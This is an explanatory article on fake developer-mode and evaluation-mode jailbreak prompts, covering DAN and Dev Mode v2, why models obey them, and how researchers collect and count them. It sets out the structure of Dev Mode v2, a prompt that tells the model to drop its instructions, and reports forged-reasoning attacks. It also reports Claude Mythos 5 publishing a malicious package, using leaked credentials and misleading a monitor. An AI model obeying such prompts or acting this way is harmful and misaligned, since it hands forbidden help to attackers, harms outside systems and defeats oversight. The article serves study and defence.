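# Fake developer-mode and evaluation-mode jailbreak prompts: how public collections spread them and how they are reused

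## Jailbreak prompts and the modes they pretend to switch on

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make an AI chatbot answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. One kind, popular since early 2023, is the fake-mode prompt. The user pastes in a passage telling the chatbot that it is now in a developer mode, a debugging session or a safety test, and that its usual rules are off. No such mode exists for a user's text to switch on, but the prompts have often worked. People have kept copying and trading them because one passage can be reused for any number of requests.

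### How a model learns to refuse

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nothing in that procedure rules out dangerous answers. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that Dolly, an open model released without the usual training on human feedback, answered about 86% of forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt.

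Developers therefore add safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, in which developers fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) on harmful queries paired with refusals. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the target answer more probable given the prompt. The target is a helpful answer for an ordinary question and a refusal for a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that a training mix with only about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to some 95% of toxic prompts.

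Large developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI changed the scoring for GPT-5. OpenAI rewarded earlier models for correctly refusing or complying. For GPT-5, it multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a completely unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is.

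A model that learns to refuse requests based on their wording can make mistakes when the wording changes. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5, the same question about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two wordings. o3 refused the version that read as a plea for instructions and fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise. Models also make the opposite mistake and refuse innocent questions. Xue and colleagues attribute this to "refusal triggers", phrases that models learn to associate with refusal because they appeared alongside refusals in training, even though some of them are harmless.

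No one has found a training method that eliminates the problem either. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three open models. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the network, does not reduce general ability, and that developers can correct with small edits. No method met all three criteria. Training gives a model a strong tendency to refuse, but other text in the conversation can sometimes outweigh it.

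### Payloads, universal jailbreaks and success rates

The word "jailbreak" comes from phones. Vice compared what ChatGPT's users were doing to jailbreaking an iPhone to run unsanctioned apps. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into two parts, using terms from computer security. The *exploit* is the passage meant to get round the safety training, and the *payload* is the harmful request that follows it.

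A universal jailbreak works with many different requests. It often ends in an empty slot where the next user can insert their own request without changing anything else, which makes it worth publishing. A single-purpose jailbreak takes effort to write and is of little use to anyone who wants something different. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild are universal for this reason.

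How well one works is a matter of its attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer, as judged by a stated rule. Suppose a tester takes 30 forbidden questions, asks each of them five times behind the same jailbreak, and gets 60 forbidden answers. That is 60 out of 150 attempts, a rate of 0.40. (Thirty questions, five times each, is what Shen and colleagues used for every forbidden subject they tested. Their rule was that the response had to answer the question. A reply that only described the topic counted as a failure.)

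Very different behavior can produce the same rate. Sixty answers could mean that the model always answers 12 of the questions and never the other 18, or that it answers all 30 on two tries out of five. The second would be much more useful to an attacker willing to keep trying. The rate also means little without a baseline. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered Shen and colleagues' questions at a rate of 0.410 with no jailbreak, so a jailbreak scoring 0.40 on that list would have achieved nothing. The baseline was this high partly because the list included subjects such as political lobbying and legal opinions, on which the model refused much less.

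Researchers also define "universal" differently. Piet and colleagues use it for a prefix that works with any payload. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses it for a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target questions in one domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, requires an attack success rate above 75% in at least one of the domains tested.

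### Who is speaking

The application around a model sends it the user's words as part of a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave, describes system messages, which come from OpenAI; developer messages, which come from whoever built the application; user messages, which come from the person typing; and tool messages, which carry material such as search results (OpenAI, 2025). No message of any type can override the spec's "root" rules.

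When instructions conflict, the higher role should win. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the example of a system message that forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a user who asks for the PIN. The model should refuse. They also state the rule exactly. Start with the set of all possible responses, *B*₀, and go down the roles in order, system, developer, user, tool. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that the *i*-th role would accept, then

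*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that overlap contains anything, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each role may narrow what the roles above it have left open. A message that would leave no acceptable response at all drops out.

Under this scheme, a passage that a user types is still a user message even if it is written to look like an official system notice, because the application sets the role whatever the wording. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats a jailbreak as a lower-ranking user instruction trying to override a higher-ranking instruction to be safe. The Model Spec goes further, with a worked example in which a real system message announces a special safety-testing mode where all safety policies lapse. The correct response to a subsequent request that a root rule forbids is still a refusal. That example dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*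 list later revisions, the most recent in August 2026, but list no change to the order of authority.

All of this describes what the model *should* do. Software attaches the label, but the model learns to defer to it through training, so that deference can fail just as refusal can. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, followed the hierarchy 84.1% of the time on average across 16 benchmarks, and that extra training raised this to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted as they went, the figures were 63.8% before the extra training and 88.2% after. One of the attacks they held back for testing inserts a fake system message, so it closely resembles the fake-mode prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, in part because no training process can cover every situation.

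A typed sentence can influence what the model writes next, but it cannot change the model's weights, which stay fixed while people chat. The "mode" is only text in one conversation and lasts only as long as that text remains there. The next conversation starts from the same weights. Piet and colleagues treat the deployed model as fixed because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks.

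A typed sentence also cannot switch off a classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless so that the company can block the harmful ones. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one classifier for the guarded model's input and another for its output. In the newer design of Cunningham and colleagues, a first check that uses little compute covers every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check, which evaluates the answer together with the question. These classifiers process the user's message only as text to label. If the announcement works on the chatbot and it starts to give a forbidden answer, the classifier can still cut the answer off.

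Attackers got past the first version of Anthropic's classifiers while they were running, by disguising their questions, or the model's answers, so that the classifiers misclassified them. The classifiers were also built to cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so only the other defences would have applied to a request about something else.

### The real developer mode and the real tests

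ChatGPT now has a real developer mode, which users turn on in their account settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it lets ChatGPT connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools, and both read and change data there. For example, a user might have it update a customer record or put a meeting in a calendar. OpenAI calls the feature "powerful but dangerous", citing planted instructions, mistakes that destroy data, and malicious servers that steal information. By default, the user has to confirm any action that writes data. OpenAI does not describe the mode as making the model refuse fewer requests.

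The fake developer mode is also older than this feature. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) reported that full tool support launched in beta in October 2025, more than two and a half years after the first "Developer Mode" jailbreaks. The shared name is unfortunate because anyone who finds an old prompt today can look up "ChatGPT developer mode" and see that a real feature has that name.

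Red-teaming, in which a company has people attack its system to find weaknesses, is also real. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs as a bounty programme in which participants looked for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the response of a model with no safeguards. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts on the final system, no one got all eight answers at that level of detail. The safeguards stayed on throughout because the company was testing them. Testers who need unrestricted output need a different model. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that "rail free" models can be very useful for safety testing and red-teaming, and that the models it deploys to the public should not behave like them.

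Ordinary safety evaluations are more routine than the prompts suggest. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI compared its training methods by taking about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, generating four answers to each, and having another model grade them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of test scenarios that measures how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Outside organisations also run tests, and in July 2026 FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on models from four companies. None of these tests requires the tester to talk the model out of its rules before starting. FAR.AI's attacks include appeals to false authority, so a claim of special permission can appear in a real evaluation, but only as one of the attacks being tested.

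The Model Spec also says that, unless explicitly instructed otherwise, the model should act as though the side effects of its actions were real, even when it is probably in a simulation or an evaluation. If the model behaved differently in tests, the results would reveal little about how it behaves after release.

### From "Do Anything Now" to "Developer Mode"

The fake modes grew out of a role-playing game. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a Reddit user called walkerspider posted a prompt asking ChatGPT to pretend to be "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character to whom the restrictions did not apply. Kotaku reproduced an early exchange in which ChatGPT, asked for the date and time, said it could not know them, then answered as DAN that it was 14 December 2022, 12:32 pm. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, interviewed walkerspider, a college student of electrical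 engineering who had spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt and wanted a neutral character, in contrast to the "evil" versions of ChatGPT then filling the forum. Another user soon wrote a DAN 3.0, and a third added a system of tokens under which DAN would "die" for slipping back into its normal self. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from forums and websites through 2023. The DAN family first appears in their data on 8 January of that year, some weeks after its invention.

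The earliest "Developer Mode" prompts in the same data date from 8 February 2023. Like the DAN prompts, they asked for a second persona, but they claimed that ChatGPT itself had a special mode in which the rules were off, whereas DAN had asked the model to play a character without rules. They averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for the basic DAN family. Shen and colleagues kept finding new ones until mid-November. On 9 June 2023, a version called "Dev Mode v2" was the most popular entry on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked.

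## What fake developer-mode and evaluation-mode prompts say, and why models accept them

Piet and colleagues reprint enough of Dev Mode v2 to show how its anonymous writer put it together. The writer first tells ChatGPT to drop its earlier instructions and act as a version of itself with Developer Mode switched on, which is the claimed special state. The writer then claims the mode arrived in mid-2022, to explain why ChatGPT, whose knowledge stops in 2021, has no information about it. The writer says the mode's purpose is to "test internal biases" and demands that ChatGPT always produce the Developer Mode answer. The prompt ends with an empty slot for the payload, which users filled in without changing anything else.

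Dev Mode v2's stated purpose makes it both a developer-mode prompt and an evaluation-mode prompt. The labels differ mostly in emphasis, with developer-mode stories focusing on special access and evaluation-mode stories on why someone would need it.

ChatGPT could not disprove the excuse about the knowledge cutoff from its training data. A language model is trained on text gathered up to some date and has no later information unless someone supplies it in the conversation. The lack of any mention of a 2022 feature in ChatGPT's training data therefore did not show that OpenAI hadn't added one. The story places the feature in mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the release also came after the cutoff, so the model could not have detected that error from its training data either.

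The testing purpose makes refusal look like a mistake, because filtered answers would be useless for measuring a model's biases. Real testers do sometimes need a model without safeguards, though they use a separate one. The writer also asks ChatGPT to confirm that it has understood by answering the first question. A model that goes along with this accepts the mode by answering, rather than accepting the mode first and then considering the request.

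### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why such passages worked, proposing two ways in which safety training fails. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this account a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks.

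Wei and colleagues call one of the failures *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or producing very unlikely text.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement and then respond to a harmful request. The instruction about the opening was harmless, so GPT-4 followed it, and text that opens with enthusiastic agreement rarely turns into a refusal. When they changed the opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving forbidden answers. In another experiment, they gave GPT-4 a list of style rules that ruled out the usual language of refusal. When they inverted the rules, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answer to any request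 in the set.

A false claim of test status fits the pattern of competing objectives. Most of the requests in a Developer Mode prompt are harmless on their own: play a part, use a certain label, show that you have understood. Training to follow instructions pushes a model to do all of these, and by the time it reaches the forbidden material, it has already begun answering as a character who does not refuse. Wei and colleagues explain DAN similarly, pointing to its dense instructions for playing the character and the label it requires at the start of each answer. The claim that the exchange is a test also makes helping seem legitimate. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes requests framed as "for research" or "for educational purposes" under competing objectives too, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful.

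The other failure is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from an enormous range of text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but safety training uses far less. The model can therefore understand and act on some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, a scheme that encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 probably learned Base64 in pretraining, but their safety training is unlikely to have included anything like it. Both models answered requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English.

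A Developer Mode prompt is in plain English, so the mismatch must be in the situation it describes. The web is full of software manuals, release notes and debugging guides in which switching on a mode changes what a program does, and a model trained on them can fluently continue a similar text. Early safety training probably included few harmful requests presented as announcements of a new product feature. If so, training a model to refuse Developer Mode prompts should stop those prompts but do little against an unfamiliar cover story. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* takes up a related idea, that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because safety training didn't cover the combination. Dev Mode v2 was already such a combination, of a persona, a pretext and a set of demands.

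Wei and colleagues tested their account by using it to design new attacks, which succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. This shows that the two ideas are useful for writing jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence about why the jailbreaks already in circulation worked. Their experiments that changed one element of a prompt at a time provide more direct evidence, but those elements were things like an opening phrase, a list of rules and an encoding, rather than a claim about testing. The models they tested also date from spring 2023.

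Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, and a more capable model may understand even more kinds of input that its safety training misses. They argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Developers have since become much better at training against familiar attacks, and some recent research covers what that training leaves out.

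### Text that sounds official

The software around a chatbot labels every message with a role, and a model should give each message the authority that its role carries. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models often rely on how the text sounds instead of the label.

They built a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations which role the model is assigning to each piece of text. They trained it on identical passages of web text wrapped in five different role labels: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only from the labels' effect on the activations. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

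In tests by Ye and colleagues, the official labels made almost no difference to how passages of private reasoning scored. The passages scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct labels and 83% with every label removed. When the researchers labeled the entire conversation as user text, the passages still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

Forged reasoning is a security problem because models rely on their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues sent six OpenAI models 313 harmful requests with forged reasoning added to the user messages, and about 60% of the attempts succeeded. The same models complied with the bare requests no more than 4% of the time, and OpenAI's own figures show the same limit for standard jailbreaks. The three GPT-5 models did better than the others against the forgeries but still failed in 17 to 52% of cases.

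The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. Forgeries that justified the answer with something absurd, such as the color of the user's shirt, did about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase the forgeries, keeping the argument but losing the target model's usual reasoning style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

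Forged reasoning is a different trick from a fake mode, so these numbers do not apply here, though the mechanism might. Ye and colleagues place user messages that imitate a system prompt in the same family of attacks, and they report that even a plain statement about who wrote a passage can change how the model interprets it internally. A fake notice styled like a real system message could gain some authority in this way.

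Dev Mode v2, though, sounds more like a user explaining something to a chatbot than like a system message. It even offers a brief summary. Role confusion probably explains fakes that look official better than it explains the classic 2023 prompts, which seem to work more because models tend to follow instructions.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a model might resist an attack. It may identify where the text really came from, in which case rewording the attack should make no difference, or it may have learned in training what that particular attack looks like. They think current defenses rely mostly on this kind of memorization. If so, a model that refuses Dev Mode v2 may have learned only to recognise that prompt, and its refusal is poor evidence that it can tell a false claim of authority from a true one.

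People disagree about how serious this is for current models. In MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, from July 2026, Ye says there is a real probability that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, likes the paper but says leading models are now much harder to attack with planted instructions because companies combine training with monitoring. Tramèr is less sure this will be enough for highly sensitive uses. Cui and Ye acknowledge that the models in their paper came out in 2025, although Cui says GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, still gave her dangerous instructions. The experiments show that training had not fixed role confusion in the models they tested, but not whether any amount of training could.

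In the same article, Cui, who has worked as a red-teamer for top labs, describes an exchange closer to the fake modes. She told an earlier version of Claude that the military was already using it. Claude denied this, but after she had it search the web, it agreed to show her how to build a weapon. Like the writer of Dev Mode v2, Cui had made a claim about the model's own situation that it apparently could not verify from its training, but a search seemed to support hers.

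### When a model notices a test

Claiming that a prompt is part of a test may help an attacker, but there is good evidence that it can also backfire. Models that believe they are being tested, correctly or not, often become more careful. Researchers call this belief *evaluation awareness*.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 open models a set of 313 forbidden requests, each inside a role-play jailbreak. In one condition the models got no information about a test. In another, the system prompt announced a formal evaluation and gave its theme, its sampling method, its scoring and its possible consequences. Fan and colleagues then counted safe answers and had another model check the written reasoning for mentions of a test. These are some of the results:

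| Model | Safe answers without the notice | Safe answers with the notice | Reasoning mentioned a test, with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 100% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 5% | 0% |

For Mistral Large, the announcement undid most of the effect of a jailbreak that had otherwise worked almost every time. Small models hardly reacted to the announcement. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception because it usually noted the test but still usually gave the forbidden answer. Fan and colleagues describe a process in which some models notice the test, fewer of those form an intention to do better, and fewer still manage it.

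Fan and colleagues suggest that models may learn this habit from human writing, which contains many examples of students guessing what the examiner wants and people adjusting their behavior under social pressure. A model doesn't have to be scheming to behave this way.

Fan and colleagues also tested the opposite false message, one suggesting that no evaluation was taking place, on models that had a memory of their five most recent test records. Mistral Large's safe answers fell from 92% to 72%, and mentions of a test in its reasoning fell from 97% to 6%. Fan and colleagues take the remaining safety as a sign that models that actively interpret their context are harder to mislead. A simpler possible explanation is that a model tends to refuse again when its own recent refusals are in its context.

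Fan and colleagues' notice differed from a fake-mode prompt in ways that probably matter, so these results may not mean that telling a chatbot it is in a test is a bad way to jailbreak it. The notice gave the theme of the evaluation and the scoring, so a model could infer that a refusal would count as a good result. Fan and colleagues also deliberately left out any instruction about how to behave, whereas a fake-mode prompt states outright that the test calls for an unrestricted answer. And the notice was in the system prompt, where a model has more reason to accept it than in a message from a user.

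"This is a test" can mean that someone will judge the answer, or that nothing is real and no one will get hurt. Fan and colleagues' notice mostly conveyed that the answer would be judged, while the fake modes mostly convey that it will have no consequences. The direction of the effect probably depends a lot on which meaning the model infers.

An experiment could show whether models comply because of the claim that they are being tested or because of the demand for an unrestricted answer. It would put a bare claim of testing in front of the same set of forbidden requests, sometimes in a system message and sometimes in the user's. It would also vary whether the supposed test rewards caution or openness, and include the demand in only half the runs. If the bare claim lowers refusals, the model's picture of its situation is causing the change. If refusals drop only when the demand is included,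 the testing story has little effect.

A model can do real damage when it treats its surroundings as unreal, as Anthropic found after a misconfiguration that involved no jailbreak. In four incidents, Claude models were working on security exercises in which the player breaks into a target machine to retrieve a secret. The prompts told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, explained that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic revised this explanation in September. Mythos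 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the setting was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, so the false statement in the prompts may have served partly as an excuse. In a later check, the model's written reasoning also led an automated monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

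### What developers tell models to do with such claims

A chatbot cannot verify a user's identity, so OpenAI tries to make it matter as little as possible whether a user who claims to be a tester is telling the truth. OpenAI explains that its Model Spec ranks hard safety boundaries above user requests, such as a request for help making a bomb. Announcing a test does not give the user more authority. Under the Spec, the model should refuse forbidden requests even when a genuine system message says the safety policies are suspended, so it does not need to work out whether a self-described tester is genuine before refusing.

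Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and plays a part in its training, leaves more to judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinize requests to unlock behavior more closely than requests to be more careful. Wrongly trusting a request for less caution can do much more harm than wrongly trusting a request for more, which usually just leads to an overcautious answer. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model that did this would become neither safer nor more compliant when told it was being evaluated.

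Under such rules, an honest researcher who makes a true statement will sometimes get the same refusal as a liar. It is also hard to train a model to follow them. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the handling of claimed authority, jailbreaks and planted instructions among the questions the constitution raises. Anthropic warns in the constitution's preface that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match what the document describes.

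## How researchers collect and sort published jailbreak prompts

Much of what researchers know about fake-mode prompts comes from two datasets. Shen and colleagues built JailbreakHub from prompts that people posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime from archived copies of the JailbreakChat voting site and a relabeled part of JailbreakHub, and added ordinary chatbot requests for comparison. The totals in both datasets depend heavily on where the researchers looked and what they counted as a jailbreak.

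### From 14 sources to 1,405 jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues collected prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats that people join through an invite link), three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They picked the Reddit forums by counting posts that mentioned ChatGPT. For Discord, they searched a directory of servers for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 results with the most members, and found six with channels for collecting prompts.

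The researchers mostly relied on users to identify the jailbreaks. In two of the Reddit forums, they considered only posts that users had labeled "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". The third forum was for jailbreaks, so they considered every post. A script then extracted text in the forum's standard format for sharing prompts, and two researchers independently reviewed the results. On the websites, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if it had a jailbreak tag or contained the word "jailbreak", and they counted everything on JailbreakChat. They sorted only the two existing datasets entirely by hand, and found two jailbreaks among the 216 prompts.

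This produced 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405, or 9.3%, were jailbreaks. That percentage is a poor measure of how common jailbreaks are, because it depends on the mix of sources. All 176 prompts from the general ChatGPT forum were jailbreaks, since the researchers had looked only at posts with a jailbreak label. On FlowGPT, a website for prompts of every kind, 405 of the 8,754 prompts were jailbreaks. Adding another general prompt library would have lowered the overall percentage without reducing the number of jailbreaks.

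To check the users' tags, three people independently labeled 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 supposedly ordinary prompts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is how often two labelers agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If the labelers called about half the prompts jailbreaks, *P*ₑ would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.925 would mean that two labelers agreed about 96% of the time. So people can recognize a jailbreak fairly consistently. But kappa doesn't measure whether the labelers agreed with users' tags, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often all three labelers judged a tag wrong.

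### Grouping near-copies into families

Many of the 1,405 prompts are edited copies of one another. To find the copies, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to convert this into a similarity score is

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

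Take three harmless sentences:

- A: Feed the cat at six.
- B: Feed the cat at ten.
- C: Our kitten eats supper in the early evening.

Turning A into B takes three substitutions in a 20-character sentence, for a similarity of 0.85. C has 44 characters, so turning A into C takes at least 24 insertions, and their similarity can't be higher than 0.45. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. That rule would link A and B but not C, even though all three are about feeding a cat.

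The threshold kept only 0.457% of the possible links, or about 4,500 out of nearly a million pairs. The researchers then divided the resulting network into families, which they call communities, with the Louvain algorithm. It looks for groups with high modularity, meaning that more of the links fall inside groups than chance would predict. Leaving aside the different strengths of the links, modularity is the sum over all groups of

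*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²

where *L* is the number of links inside the group, *d* is the total number of links its members have (counted member by member), and *m* is the number of links in the whole network. The algorithm starts with every prompt in its own group and moves prompts one at a time into whichever neighboring group raises modularity most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

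The result was 131 families. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. A family can include two prompts that are too different to link directly, as long as intermediate versions connect them.

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. Shen and colleagues read 11 of the larger ones and named them, calling the Developer Mode family "Advanced". Its ten most distinctive terms are combinations of four words: "ChatGPT", "developer", "mode" and "enabled". The family scored 0.878, the second highest of the 11, on a measure of how close a family's prompts are to each other in the network. This suggests that people mostly copied the Developer Mode text with small changes.

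Edit distance finds copies but doesn't detect when two prompts use the same idea in different words. A developer-mode prompt written in entirely new words would probably start a new family, so 131 is a count of wordings rather than tactics. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counted tactics more directly, using GPT-4 to identify those in each prompt and then grouping them by meaning. It found 510 distinct tactics in 666 published "DAN" templates, and 5,688 in 16,854 prompts from logs of real chats. Published collections probably miss many of the tactics users try, but these counts exaggerate the gap because the chat logs supplied 25 times as many prompts.

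### Estimating use from votes

Because a list of prompts doesn't show how often people used them, Piet and colleagues tried to estimate usage from votes on JailbreakChat, where logged-in users could vote a prompt up or down and change their vote later. They recovered 188 snapshots of the site from the Internet Archive, dated February 26 to December 27, 2023. After they dropped prompts that needed several messages or had no slot for a payload, 76 distinct prompts remained.

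The snapshots were unevenly spaced, so the researchers estimated the votes in between by drawing a straight line from one snapshot to the next. They treated the day each prompt peaked in net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the day it became known, and ignored its earlier votes.

They then imagined two kinds of user. Novices want something that works and tend to find well-known prompts, so their chance of picking a prompt is proportional to its net votes, *v*. Experienced users follow trends, so their chance is proportional to how fast its net votes are rising, d*v*/d*t*. A prompt gets no weight if the relevant value is zero or negative. Dividing each prompt's weight by the total gives its probability.

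Suppose, to take an invented example, that the site lists three prompts:

| Prompt | Net votes | Daily gain | Novices' choice | Experienced users' choice | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 150 | 6 | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 50 | 2 | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Prompt B comes out ahead with half of A's votes because it is rising three times as fast.

Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts for each day, using the novice or the experienced rule with equal probability for each draw. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks, so each of the 76 texts appears about 39 times on average, each time with a different harmful question. These jailbreaks make up more than three-quarters of the roughly 3,900 in JailbreaksOverTime.

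This is a simulation of use, and nobody observed a person sending any of those 3,000 prompts. The paper's abstract describes the dataset as "timestamped real user interactions", which is misleading for this part, although the methods section does call the sample synthetic. The even split between novices and experts is an assumption. So is the idea that votes track use at all, since someone who copied a prompt without logging in left no vote.

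The simulation looks especially unreliable for the later months. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the change in the simulation after that comes from people voting on a nearly fixed list, while new prompts were appearing elsewhere.

### Relabeling JailbreakHub

Piet and colleagues turned to JailbreakHub for the rest of their jailbreaks. They wanted examples for training detectors but found its labels too inaccurate for that. Many of the prompts labeled as jailbreaks had no payload or worked for only one purpose. This criticism partly reflects a difference in purpose, since Shen and colleagues hadn't designed the dataset for detection.

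Piet and colleagues began with 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks and removed duplicates, which left 2,674. They used keywords to exclude 1,036 single-purpose role-play prompts, all from FlowGPT. These were often long stories meant to get explicit content out of a poorly safeguarded model, and they had no place to insert a different request. The researchers then searched for stock phrases common in universal jailbreaks, such as "if you have understood". They found 318 candidates, of which 223 passed a manual check.

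The researchers sorted the remaining 1,320 by hand into six categories, including harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions to the user on using a prompt. They found 643 universal jailbreaks without a payload and 72 with one.

Piet and colleagues give the total as 900, but 223, 643 and 72 add up to 938, which is also the total implied by their chart's caption. Either way, only about a third of the deduplicated "jailbreaks" were universal.

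Applying that fraction to Shen and colleagues' 1,405 jailbreaks would be a mistake, because Piet and colleagues started with more than twice as many. They excluded 1,036 from FlowGPT alone, where Shen and colleagues had counted 405. Piet and colleagues may have used a later, larger release of the data, but they don't explain the difference.

### How the definition changes the count

The relabeling doesn't mean that two-thirds of the prompts were harmless, because a story that gets one kind of forbidden content out of a chatbot is still a jailbreak. Such a story is less worrying than a prompt that thousands of people could reuse for anything, but a headline total counts them together.

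Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined 2.2 million logged conversations, so they observed real use, which Piet and colleagues had to simulate. They used software to score messages for toxicity rather than looking for jailbreak techniques. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored at least 0.5, and as a successful one if the chatbot's side did too. This rule counts swearing at a chatbot as a jailbreak attempt even if the reply is polite, and it might miss a calmly worded Developer Mode prompt.

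Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, merged jailbreak data from 48 sources into JailbreakDB, a set of 445,752 entries that they call the largest public jailbreak dataset. Some entries are undisguised harmful requests, which are marked in a separate column. Some of the sources are automated attack methods rather than places where people share prompts.

| Data | What counted as a jailbreak | Count |
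|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub, Shen and colleagues | Mostly, prompts that users had tagged as jailbreaks | 1,405 of 15,140 prompts |
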